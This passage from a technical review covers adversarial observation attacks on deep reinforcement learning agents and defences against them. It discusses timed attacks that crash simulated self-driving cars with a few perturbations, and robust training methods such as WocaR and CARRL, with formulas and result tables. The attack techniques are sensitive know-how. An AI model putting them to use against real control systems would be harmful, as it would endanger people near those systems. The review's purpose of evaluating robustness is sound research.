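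Mo and colleagues also made each strike faster. Carlini and Wagner's method runs a new search for every image, but an adversary has to finish before the agent acts. Mo and colleagues therefore built a database of *universal perturbations* in advance. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many inputs (*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2021). During the attack, the adversary only has to look up the perturbation that induces the action it wants. This suits a game like Pong, which has six actions. Fan and colleagues point out that such perturbations are much harder to prepare when the agent can choose any value in a continuous range, as in steering.

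Later work on driving suggests that training the adversary remains difficult. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, found that strict limits on the number of strikes made training unstable because the adversary explored too little. They had it learn from earlier successful attacks. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, also separated the decision to strike from the choice of which sensor to delay, and trained the second choice only on steps when a strike took place.

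### Doing more damage by attacking less

All the timed attacks so far aim to match the every-step attack while attacking at fewer steps. Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report a timed attack that did more damage than attacking at every step. Their Tentative Frame Attack is for continuous control, where the preference rule does not apply. They kept the method of perturbing observations fixed and trained only the choice of when to use it, based on a theory of which frames are best to attack.

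A timed attack can do more damage than an every-step attack because the every-step attacks in use are not the best possible. The best possible one would do at least as much damage as any timed attack, since an adversary that may attack at every step can also choose to do nothing at some of them. Most early methods choose each perturbation without working out how the environment will respond, so they may miss the worst action, as *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. Suppose such an attack makes a walking robot lean left at one step and right at the next. The two errors partly cancel out, and the robot stays up. If the adversary skipped every second attack, the robot would fall to the left.

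Good timing can thus make up for poorly chosen perturbations. An agent's score under a simple attack at every step may therefore not be the lowest an attacker can force, and a developer who tests only with such attacks could overestimate the agent's robustness.

### Recent results on similar tasks

*CIVA* (2026) tests world-model agents, which learn an internal model of their environment from images. From step 200 onward, the attack alters every image by up to 24 of 255 brightness levels. It cut the agent's reward by 86% in Pong, but by only 26% on a task in which a simulated two-legged robot walks. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, three strikes were enough to make the agent fail at Walker2d. These results do not conflict, because the agents and perturbations differ and the walking task in *CIVA* comes from a set of tasks in which a fall does not end the episode.

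Another reason world-model agents may be vulnerable to occasional strikes is that they carry a memory from one step to the next, so one false image can affect decisions after the interference stops. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for such agents in continuous control, includes an attack on every nth image to find the lowest frequency that destabilises the agent. This schedule doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, so an adversary that chose when to strike might succeed with fewer strikes.

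For some control systems, it is possible to calculate a minimum number of strikes before running any attack. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* does this for an adversary that jams a controller, so that the machine keeps repeating the last command it received. Let V measure how far the machine is from balance, starting at V_0, and suppose that it crashes when V reaches V_crit. If each jammed step can multiply V by at most G², the number of jammed steps needed is at least:

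log(V_crit / V_0) / (2 log G)

Rounded up, the formula gives 9 steps for a pendulum, 3 for a pole on a cart and 5 for a drone. The learned adversary needed about 23, 22 and 19 steps on average. The formula's figures are low because it assumes the machine always drifts in the direction that unbalances it fastest, and because it uses a simplified model of the machine's motion.

Sun and colleagues' antagonist needed only two attacks to defeat a controller balancing a similar pole on a cart. It could make the controller push the wrong way, whereas a jammer can only stop the controller from correcting itself. The minimum number of attacks needed to defeat an agent therefore depends on what each attack can do as well as on its timing.

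## Robust training at every step, and weighting the critical states

The defences described so far are simple, such as retraining an agent on perturbed images or smoothing its input. From 2020, researchers developed methods for training agents to withstand any change to their observations up to a chosen size. Most of these methods use *uniform robustness training*, which aims to make the agent equally resistant in all states. A 2022 method, WocaR-RL, adds *critical-state hardening* by putting more weight on states in which a wrong action would lose more reward.

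### Penalising changes in the policy

An observation attack works when a small change in the input leads to a different action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add a penalty for such changes during training. Their method is called SA regularisation, where SA stands for "state-adversarial". Let B(s) be the set of observations that an adversary could substitute for the true state s, usually all those in which no input value differs by more than ε. The penalty has the form:

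Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

Here D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. A DQN agent has no action probabilities, so its penalty uses action values. If a* is the action the agent takes when undisturbed, the penalty is:

Σ_s max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The term in square brackets is positive if some permitted observation makes another action look better than a*. The penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least c for every permitted observation.

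Finding the worst observation exactly is hard. One solution is *convex relaxation*, which calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every output the adversary could produce. Training then reduces an upper bound on the penalty. The same ranges can sometimes prove that no permitted change would alter the agent's action in a given state.

Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem showing that the best possible adversary can reduce the agent's total discounted reward by at most α times the largest change it can cause in the action probabilities of any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. An agent can never lose more than 200 times the largest reward, so the theorem is informative only if the probabilities shift by less than about 1% in every state. It supports the general approach but is of little use for predicting a real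 agent's score.

The theorem also concerns the worst state, but the penalty is a sum over all the states in a sample, which is easier to minimise. A critical state that comes up rarely adds little to this sum, even if the agent is very vulnerable there.

The penalty helped much in practice. The Pong tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that refines each perturbation over several small steps. With a perturbation size of 1/255, or one brightness step, an ordinary DQN agent lost every point, while the agent trained with the penalty (SA-DQN) won every point. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary agent's reward from 3,168 to 734, and that of an agent trained with the penalty from 3,704 to 1,224. Both Hopper agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method for robot control. A PPO agent that was simply attacked during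 half of its training steps performed badly even with no adversary present, scoring 174.

### Limiting the worst-case loss

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use the same kind of output ranges in a method called RADIAL. A training *loss* is the quantity that training tries to minimise, and RADIAL combines two of them:

L = κ L_nom + (1 − κ) L_adv

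L_nom is the ordinary loss, L_adv accounts for attacks, and κ sets their relative weight. For PPO agents, L_adv is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under any permitted perturbation. It is calculated by assuming the adversary can lower the probability of each good action to the bottom of its range and raise the probability of each bad action to the top.

For DQN agents, Oikarinen and colleagues found another version more effective. If a is the action taken and y is any action with a lower value, then:

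L_adv = average of Σ_y [Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)] · overlap(s, y)

The overlap measures how far the highest value that y could appear to have under attack exceeds the lowest value that a could appear to have, plus a safety margin. If there is no overlap, the adversary cannot make the agent switch to y.

This version multiplies each overlap by the reward at stake, so it is not purely uniform. In the earlier example, where the state's actions are valued at 10, 9.9 and −20, an overlap with the disastrous action counts 300 times as much as an equal overlap with the second-best one. SA regularisation does not distinguish between a harmless change of action and a disastrous one.

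### Training against a learned adversary

SA regularisation and RADIAL consider one state at a time, but an agent can be vulnerable because of the route it takes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid containing traps. The agent stores its policy in a table, so there is no neural network to attack. It still repeatedly walks into a trap when an adversary shifts its apparent position by one square.

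Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains a second agent to plan such attacks:

1. Hold the agent's policy fixed and train the adversary by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent on the observations it perturbs.
3. Repeat both steps.

On two robot-running tasks, earlier attacks had left the robot with a small positive reward, but the learned adversary made it run backwards and collect a large negative one. ATLA also worked better when the agent had a memory, because the agent can't rely on a single observation that an adversary may have altered.

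In an Atari game, the adversary would have to learn to produce a whole image at every step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits this work between two components in an attack called PA-AD. One learns which way to push the agent's action probabilities, which involves at most 18 actions in Atari. The other computes an image that pushes them that way. PA-ATLA trains the agent and this stronger adversary in alternation.

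### WocaR-RL

Training a second agent roughly doubles the computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by estimating the worst case directly. Its method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), has three parts.

The first part estimates how much reward the agent would collect if an adversary attacked at every future step. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that the adversary can induce in state s with a permitted perturbation. The *worst-attack Bellman operator* updates an estimate Q as follows:

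(T Q)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This formula uses the worst next action that the adversary could make the agent take, whereas the ordinary version uses the action that the agent would take next. Each update shrinks the largest error in the estimate to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge on the true worst-case value.

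Suppose an agent can go home by a short path that passes a bomb or by a longer path. Without an attack, the short path earns 10 points and the long one earns 8. On the short path, an adversary can make the agent step on the bomb, for a total of −20. On the long path, it can only force a detour, which reduces the total to 7. Ignoring discounting, the short path therefore has the higher ordinary action value (10 against 8), but the long path has the higher value under the worst attack (7 against −20).

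WocaR trains a network, the *worst-attack critic*, to estimate these values. For each recorded step, it uses convex relaxation to find the actions that the adversary could induce in the next state. It then moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the critic's lowest estimate for those actions. Training the critic needs no extra play because it uses the agent's ordinary experience. The relaxation may include actions that no real perturbation could induce, so the estimates tend to be too low.

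The second part trains the policy to prefer actions with high worst-attack values as well as high ordinary values. The third part is SA regularisation with a weight for each state:

L_reg = average of w(s) · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

The weight w(s) is the value spread, the highest minus the lowest action value in state s. It determines how strongly training discourages changes in the policy. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found a high weight when the ball was close to the paddle and a low weight when every action led to about the same result.

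In the earlier hypothetical episode, five critical steps put 10 points each at stake and the other 95 put 0.1 each. If an adversary could change the policy equally at every step, the critical steps would make up 5% of the unweighted penalty and 84% of the weighted one.

Because the weight applies to the whole state, one disastrous action in that state also increases the penalty for a harmless switch between two good actions. RADIAL avoids this by weighting actions individually.

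Liang and colleagues tested DQN agents on four Atari games at a perturbation size of 3/255. The table shows average scores under PA-AD, the strongest attack they used, and, for comparison, WocaR's score without an attack.

| Game | No defence | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR | WocaR, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 31.2 |
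| BankHeist | 102 | 489 | 508 | 754 | 1,220 |
| RoadRunner | 203 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 | 44,156 |

In BankHeist, WocaR scored 54% more than SA-DQN and 48% more than RADIAL. Under PGD, which does not plan ahead, it scored only 3% more than either. WocaR was still far from secure, since PA-AD cut its score by more than a third in BankHeist and by more than four fifths in RoadRunner.

### How much the weighting contributes

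The table does not show whether the weight w(s) helps, because WocaR also differs from the other methods in its critic and its policy training. To test the weight separately, Liang and colleagues ran PPO agents with and without it on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant). They also added it to SA-PPO, the PPO version of SA regularisation. WocaR became less robust without the weight on all four robots, and SA-PPO became more robust with it. On HalfCheetah, the weight helped WocaR most against the learned attacks. They plotted these results without giving the scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

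The SA-PPO comparison is the clearest evidence that weighting critical states helps, but there are two complications. The first is that the weight in these experiments is not the value spread. PPO does not estimate action values, so Liang and colleagues used:

w(s) = V(s) − lowest worst-attack value of any action in s

V(s) is the reward expected from s without an attack. This weight includes the harm later attacks could do, which the value spread leaves out. The ablations therefore support a related measure but do not test the value spread used for the Atari agents.

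Multiplying the penalty by w(s) also changes its overall strength, unless the weights average 1. The published algorithm for DQN agents normalises the weights, but the one for PPO agents does not. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger penalty everywhere. A run with a constant weight equal to the average of w(s) would show whether it does.

Liang and colleagues concluded that most of WocaR's improvement came from training the policy on worst-attack values. When they removed the whole weighted penalty, the agents became less robust but still did well compared with ATLA.

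### Why resistance at every step covers timed attacks

None of the uniform methods tries to predict when an adversary will strike. In principle this is no weakness because, as noted earlier, an adversary that may attack at every step can also hold back at some of them. At the same perturbation size, it follows that:

lowest return under every-step attacks ≤ lowest return under timed attacks ≤ return without an attack

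If a developer could prove that an agent scores at least 500 against every attack of a given size made at every step, the agent would also score at least 500 against every timed attack of that size. The proof would hold however many steps the attacker targeted and however the attacker chose them, and the developer would not need to know which states are critical.

The theory behind SA regularisation describes an adversary that reacts only to the current state, whereas a timed adversary may also count its remaining strikes. If the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on its current observation, the best every-step adversary needs no memory, and a timed adversary cannot do more damage than it by counting. The same holds for an agent with memory if the state includes the contents of that memory.

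Pong comes close to the ideal case. Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation of up to 1/255 would have changed any of SA-DQN's actions in the test episodes. The games would therefore have played out exactly as before, with the same scores, no matter which steps an attacker chose.

### Where the argument stops helping

Zhang and colleagues write that certifying a minimum reward is impossible for most tasks. They could certify 98.4% of SA-DQN's actions in BankHeist as unchanged by perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel, but only 47.5% in RoadRunner. Even 98.4% leaves about 16 uncertified actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. A timed adversary might not be able to change all of these, but it would concentrate on the ones it could. The percentage of certified steps is therefore a poor measure of protection against timed attacks unless it also accounts for how much each step matters.

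Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the worst case by assuming that, at each step, the agent takes the lowest-valued action that its output ranges do not rule out. In RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD but zero on this measure, which leaves its true worst-case score very uncertain. The PGD score shows only that one attack failed, while the zero may reflect attacks that no real perturbation could carry out. Computing the exact worst case is impractical because finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with episode length.

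Training is also approximate, because a learned adversary may not find the best attack. An agent trained against it can remain vulnerable to a better one, possibly a timed attack like that of Qiaoben and colleagues.

The argument also requires both attacks to have the same perturbation size. An adversary that attacks only three times may be willing to make larger changes than one that alters every image. Robustness can drop abruptly when perturbations exceed the size used in training. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, SA-DQN, trained at 1/255, still won every point in Pong at 3/255 but scored −19.75 at 5/255. At 5/255, RADIAL kept a perfect score in Pong, but its RoadRunner score was 23,820, down from 44,445 at 1/255. These attacks altered every frame, so the results do not show how many larger perturbations a timed adversary would need.

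A developer could train for larger perturbations everywhere, but robustness can reduce performance when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. The policy that performs best without an adversary collects 100 points in that setting but none under attack. A policy that chooses at random collects 50 points in both cases, because it doesn't use its observations and altering them has no effect.

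Trained agents can show the same trade-off. In Liang and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah without an attack, an ordinary PPO agent scored 7,117, while the robust agents WocaR, RADIAL and SA-PPO scored 6,032, 4,724 and 3,632. On Hopper, all the robust agents beat the ordinary one. But when WocaR put more emphasis on worst-attack values, its reward under attack rose and its ordinary reward fell. Because robustness is inexact and can reduce ordinary reward, a developer may do better to favour critical states and accept some vulnerability where mistakes do little harm.

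### Advis and a harder test

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, introduced a method called Advis that needs neither a second agent nor a worst-attack critic. It reuses episodes recorded during ordinary training. For each recorded action, it calculates an approximate worst-case probability π_wc, using RADIAL's rule for good and bad actions. It then weights the rewards by the product of these ratios over the steps so far:

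ρ_t = product over k = 0, …, t of π_wc(a_k | s_k) / π_old(a_k | s_k)

π_old is the policy that recorded the episode. If the agent took a good action with probability 0.8 and an attack could reduce this to 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. Three such steps in a row give a weight of 0.125, so the estimate takes account of damage that builds up over several steps. Over long episodes the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormous, so Advis uses short stretches of each episode and raises the perturbation size gradually during training. It has no separate weight for critical states.

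To test the defences, Andam and colleagues attacked each agent with 2,328 learned attackers, far more than the 30 to 200 they describe as typical. They trained 1,296 of these with PA-AD and 600 with ATLA's method. The other 432 used Robust Sarsa, which learns action values for the agent and uses them to compute perturbations. The table gives each method's reward without an attack, then under the most damaging attacker.

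| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularisation | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

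Advis had the best worst-case reward on all three robots, and WocaR had the worst. But WocaR had the highest ordinary reward on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, while Advis had the lowest on Hopper. Results on Walker2d varied widely between runs. Advis lost its protection as perturbations grew. On Walker2d, doubling the perturbation size from 0.05 to 0.1 cut its reward under Robust Sarsa from 3,190 to 910.

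WocaR's collapse is striking because Liang and colleagues had reported a reward of 4,269 on HalfCheetah under PA-AD. One possible reason is that Andam and colleagues used more attackers. They also rewrote the code, used a newer version of the simulator and gave the agents networks without memory.

The comparison gives little evidence about the weight w(s) in particular. According to Andam and colleagues, WocaR's published code leaves out the weights described in the paper, so that code cannot reproduce the ablation. Their own algorithm for WocaR includes the weighted penalty. But they also say they removed SA regularisation from other methods to test each one separately, and it is unclear whether they did this for WocaR.

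They trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, and identified the most damaging 5% against each of six defences. These settings had little overlap across defences, so those that worked well against one agent often failed against another. A developer who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on a second could easily mistake the second for robust. Average results can also be misleading, because an agent may do well against most attackers and fail completely against a few.

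The main experiments on SA regularisation, RADIAL, WocaR and Advis do not include a timed adversary. Zhang and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' timed attack but do not test their agents against it. Such a test would have to adjust the threshold or attack budget separately for each agent, since there is no reason to expect these settings to transfer between agents better than learning rates do. It would also test WocaR's weighting more directly. If the weight protects critical states, removing it should hurt the agent more under a timed attack than under one spread evenly over the episode.

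## A self-driving car turning left: attacks at the dangerous moments and training against them

An *unprotected left turn* takes a car across the path of other traffic with no signal to stop that traffic. A small error in speed matters little on the approach, but it can cause a crash during the few seconds the car takes to cross the intersection. Fan and colleagues used this manoeuvre in 2024 to test a timed attack on simulated self-driving cars. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent on the same manoeuvre against much the same attack. Their method, criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), is a form of critical-state hardening, and they argue that it protects a car better than training against attacks at every step.

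### The task and the adversary

Both teams used SUMO, a traffic simulator. The driving agent controls only the car's acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 metres per second squared, and the top speed is 15 m/s (54 km/h). At each step it receives 26 numbers: its own speed and heading, plus the distance, direction, speed and heading of six nearby vehicles. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the reward at each step is:

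r_t = v_t / 15 − c_t

Here v_t is the car's speed, and c_t is 1 if the car crashes at that step and 0 otherwise. The direct penalty for a crash is therefore no more than the car earns in one step at full speed. Most of the loss is the reward the car would have collected afterwards.

The adversary is a second agent, trained with PPO. It observes the true state, the acceleration the driver is about to choose and the number of strikes it has left. It outputs two numbers. The first is between −1 and 1, and the adversary strikes if it is at least 0. The second is a target acceleration for the driver. When the adversary strikes, it uses the fast gradient sign method or PGD to alter the driver's 26 inputs and move the driver's output towards that target.

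Sun and colleagues had rewarded their learned adversary with the negative of the victim's reward. On this task, such an adversary could do well just by making the car crawl. Fan and colleagues instead gave theirs a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Attacked cars generally drove slightly faster than undisturbed ones, because the adversary pushed them towards collisions.

Ending each training episode at the adversary's last strike keeps useless steps out of the data, but if that strike causes a crash two steps later, the episode is already over and the adversary gets no reward. This may teach it to keep a strike in reserve. Xiong and Chang's later attack avoids the problem by rewarding any collision within a fixed number of steps after a strike.

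Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box because the adversary sees only the driver's observations and actions. But the fast gradient sign method and PGD both use a network's gradients, so the adversary would also need the driver's weights or a substitute network.

### How often the cars crashed

Fan and colleagues attacked four kinds of driving agent. Three were trained with standard methods, namely PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. The fourth, FNI-RL, also estimates how dangerous the current state is and learns to avoid danger. They compared the timed attack with three others. The first used an adversary trained in the same way that attacked at every step, and the second tried to induce a random acceleration at every step. The third overrode the accelerator directly instead of perturbing the inputs, which shows how well the timed attack would work if every perturbation succeeded.

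The table gives collision rates over 100 episodes, with the average number of strikes in brackets. The perturbations come from the fast gradient sign method.

| Driver | No attack | Timed attack | Every-step attack | Random accelerations | Direct override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.5) | 98% (17.4) | 46% (25.8) | 100% (1.6) |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.7) | 94% (20.1) | 47% (24.6) | 100% (3.9) |
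| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.0) | 100% (17.4) | 76% (22.2) | 94% (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 100% (16.7) | 49% (23.9) | 94% (2.8) |

The timed attack caused nearly as many crashes as the every-step attack with about a seventh of the strikes. Its crash rate was also close to the direct override's, so better perturbations would add little. With PGD, the timed attack made the SAC driver crash in 98% of episodes and the every-step attack in only 79%, so the every-step adversary had clearly not learned the best attack available to it.

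Fan and colleagues summarise their results as a collision rate of more than 90% within three attacks in most cases. Three is an average over episodes, and some crashes took more attacks. Across the four drivers and both ways of computing perturbations, five of the eight collision rates exceeded 90%, and one of those five took 3.4 attacks on average. When they capped the number of attacks during testing, a cap of three or four gave a collision rate above 70% in most cases. This figure is more relevant to an adversary who can make only three or four attacks.

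A larger budget during training made little difference to how often the adversary struck. Against FNI-RL, adversaries trained with budgets of five, six and seven strikes all caused crashes in 86% of episodes, and those with nine and ten did so in 94%. All of them used about three strikes on average. Keeping a strike in reserve does not fully explain this, since an adversary with ten strikes could still use nine. Most crashes probably needed no more than three or four strikes.

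Traffic density, defined in these experiments as the probability that a new vehicle arrives in a given second (0.5 by default), mattered more. In dense traffic (0.7), the car crashed in 88% to 98% of episodes under the timed attack, depending on the driver and the perturbation method. In light traffic (0.3), the range was 64% to 84%. The crash rate under the direct override also fell, to between 70% and 84%, which suggests that the adversary was limited by the number of cars to hit rather than by its control of the driver. Even without an attack, the PPO driver crashed in 32% of light-traffic episodes, so the light-traffic figures include some crashes that would have happened anyway.

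To combine damage and rarity in one score, Fan and colleagues define *attack efficiency* as:

AE = CR · e^(−k · ANA)

CR is the collision rate, ANA is the average number of attacks per episode, and k sets the penalty for each attack. They use k = 0.05, so each extra attack lowers the score by about 5%. For the PPO driver in the table, the timed attack scores 0.85 and the every-step attack 0.41. They report an average improvement of 160% over the every-step attack at the default density, although the individual scores they list give about 120%. Both figures depend heavily on k, whose value they don't justify. With k = 0.01, the timed attack on the PPO driver would score only 14% higher than the every-step attack, and with k = 0.1 it would score more than four times as high.

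The drivers also had little training. Fan and colleagues trained each for 12,000 steps, the equivalent of 400 full-length episodes, and the TD3 driver completed only 72% of its turns without attacks. The results show that a few attacks are enough to crash such a driver, but they are weaker evidence about drivers trained for millions of steps, as is common in other work on simulated control.

Fan and colleagues announce ablation studies in their introduction, but the December 2024 version contains none. It is therefore unknown how much the adversary gained from seeing the driver's intended action, from knowing its remaining budget, or from the shortened training episodes.

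### Learning from earlier attacks

In a 2025 follow-up paper, Fan and colleagues made training under a small budget more stable by giving the adversary an example to follow. They recorded attacks by previously trained adversaries in several traffic scenarios, discarded the failed attacks and removed many of the steps in which the adversary did not strike. They then trained an "expert" network to imitate what remained.

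A new adversary starts out close to this expert and gradually becomes independent. Its training objective includes a penalty for differing from the expert, with a weight β that depends on its recent results:

β = η · (average of R* − R_i over the last K episodes)^k

R* is the best possible reward in an episode, R_i is the reward the adversary earned in episode i, and η and k are constants. Since a collision earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average is the share of recent episodes without a collision. The expert therefore constrains the adversary less as the adversary improves. A fixed weight would hold the adversary back once it surpassed the expert. This mattered because the expert caused a crash in only 51% of left turns under the tightest limits.

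Fan and colleagues added a second task, merging onto a main road from a ramp. They allowed the attacker four strikes per episode and a perturbation size of 0.05. The table shows collision rates averaged over five training runs.

| Driver | Left turn, no expert | Left turn, with expert | Merging, no expert | Merging, with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55% | 64% | 83% | 83% |
| SAC | 72% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
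| TD3 | 39% | 81% | 66% | 56% |

Averaged over all six cases, the expert raised the collision rate from 64% to 72%. Half of the cases barely changed or got worse, and almost all of the average gain comes from the TD3 driver's left turn. Without that case, the gain is under 2 percentage points. The expert's clearest benefit in that turn was consistency, as the standard deviation between training runs fell from 23 points to less than 1. Some runs without the expert had evidently failed to find a good attack, so in tests of a defence, a driver can look robust merely because one adversary trained badly.

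The collision rates on the left turn are lower than in 2024. The drivers were safer, crashing in at most 2% of episodes without attacks, and the adversary could attack only four times. Fan and colleagues trained each adversary for 512,000 steps and each driver for only 14,000.

### How CARRL trains a driver

CARRL alternates between training a driver and training an adversary. The adversary is close to the 2024 design. It has the same inputs and outputs, earns a reward only for a safety-critical failure such as a collision, and may strike at most five times in a 30-step episode. A moment counts as critical if the adversary has learned that a strike there tends to cause a crash, so CARRL needs no threshold and no formula for danger like the value spread.

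Like Mo and colleagues, Wei and colleagues use separate outputs for the decision to strike and the choice of acceleration to induce. With x_t = 1 for a strike and 0 otherwise, the training objective at each step is:

J = J_trigger + x_t · J_action

The second term disappears when the adversary holds back, so it learns which acceleration to induce only from actual strikes.

The driver learns with SAC, which stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. Because the adversary has so few strikes, these samples would seldom include attacked steps, so CARRL keeps attacked and clean steps in separate buffers and takes half of every 64-step batch from each. If the adversary uses all five strikes in a full-length episode, one step in six is attacked, and the driver trains on each attacked step five times as often as on each clean one.

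The driver's goal is to collect as much reward as it can while reacting to an attacked observation much as it would to the true one:

maximise E[Σ_t γ^t r_t]

subject to E[D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)) | attacked steps] ≤ 0.1

Here s is the true observation, s̃ is the altered one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In practice, the driver minimises a single loss:

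L = L_SAC + λ (D̄ − 0.1)

L_SAC is SAC's ordinary loss, which favours actions with high estimated value while keeping some randomness in the policy. D̄ is the average divergence over the attacked half of the batch. The weight λ rises while D̄ is above 0.1 and falls while D̄ is below it, but never drops below zero.

The constraint resembles the SA regularisation of Zhang and colleagues, but that method searches for the worst permitted observation in every sampled state, while CARRL uses only the perturbations its adversary made. This concentrates training on dangerous moments and avoids the computation needed to search other states. However, the driver gets no consistency training in any dangerous state the adversary did not attack.

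Wei and colleagues train the driver, then the adversary, and repeat this for many rounds. As the driver learns to resist one pattern of attacks, the adversary can look for another.

### CARRL's results

Wei and colleagues compared CARRL with six other drivers under an attack limited to five strikes. PPO, SAC and TD3 have no special protection. SAC-Lag adds a safety constraint to SAC, and FNI is the danger-estimating method from the earlier experiments. Of the six, only DARRL, a 2024 method, trains against perturbed observations, which it does at every step. The table gives the share of turns completed without a collision for three perturbation sizes, and the average speed without an attack.

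| Driver | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 18% | 13% | 10% | 13.0 |
| SAC | 89% | 43% | 13% | 9% | 12.8 |
| TD3 | 87% | 42% | 18% | 11% | 12.8 |
| SAC-Lag | 96% | 68% | 48% | 39% | 12.7 |
| FNI | 100% | 44% | 23% | 13% | 12.6 |
| DARRL | 82% | 48% | 42% | 35% | 12.7 |
| CARRL | 100% | 96% | 96% | 61% | 11.0 |

CARRL beat every other driver by a wide margin at all three attack sizes, though its collision rate rose from 4% at size 0.05 to 39% at 0.07. It also led at other traffic densities. In light traffic, its turn completion rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, and in dense traffic it completed more than half of its turns even at 0.07.

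To compare timed and every-step training more directly, Wei and colleagues built a variant called HFRRL (high-frequency robust reinforcement learning). It replaces CARRL's training adversary with one that can attack at every step, without a budget limit. CARRL outperformed both HFRRL and DARRL without an attack and under the timed attack.

The result was less clear when the attack came at every step. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than HFRRL's, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. An episode can end in a completed turn, a collision or neither, so CARRL must have left more turns unfinished. If both figures are percentage points, like most of the differences Wei and colleagues report, CARRL's share of unfinished episodes was about 33 percentage points higher than HFRRL's. Not finishing is much better than crashing, but it looks more like hesitation under attack than a learned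 ability to complete the turn despite it.

### Good timing or clean practice

Wei and colleagues conclude that training is more effective when it concentrates on critical moments. Their only test of this that keeps the rest of the method the same is the comparison with HFRRL, which attacks the driver at every step. But this changes the share of clean training samples as well as the timing of the attacks. HFRRL's driver rarely sees an accurate observation during training, whereas half of CARRL's training samples are clean. Wei and colleagues blame the scarcity of clean samples for the reckless driving of HFRRL and DARRL. If they are right, CARRL's advantage may come from practising in normal conditions, regardless of when the attacks occur.

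An adversary that attacked at five random steps per episode would help to separate the two explanations, because the driver would see as many attacked and clean steps as in CARRL and only the timing would differ. If CARRL still performed better, its focus on critical moments would explain the advantage. Another useful control would attack at every step in some episodes and at no steps in the others.

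Wei and colleagues also ran no version of CARRL without the split buffers, without the consistency constraint or without the adversary's separate outputs. The constraint alone might account for much of the gain, since DARRL and the unprotected drivers are trained differently in many ways.

Training against attacks at every step also need not ruin ordinary driving. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) had already trained a driver called IGCARL on the same left turn against a learned adversary that attacked at every step. They added one constraint to keep the driver's reactions consistent and another to discourage actions that the adversary's network rated as likely to cause a crash. IGCARL completed every undisturbed turn at 12.6 m/s, and 87% of turns under an every-step attack of size 0.05. Wei and colleagues cite this work, which has several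 of the same authors, but do not include IGCARL in their comparison. They also leave out the uniform methods most often used as benchmarks elsewhere, such as SA regularisation and RADIAL.

### Weak baselines and a slower car

DARRL, the one published every-step method in the comparison, may have performed unusually badly in Wei and colleagues' experiments. It completed 82% of undisturbed turns there but 98.5% in the IGCARL experiments, while plain SAC completed 89% in one and 100% in the other. The baselines also ranked differently. Under the every-step attack of size 0.05 in the IGCARL experiments, DARRL completed 68% of turns and SAC-Lag 5%. Under CARRL's timed attack of the same size, DARRL completed 42% and SAC-Lag 48%. The different attacks may explain part of this reversal, but they cannot explain DARRL's much lower completion rate in Wei and colleagues' experiments when it was not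 under attack.
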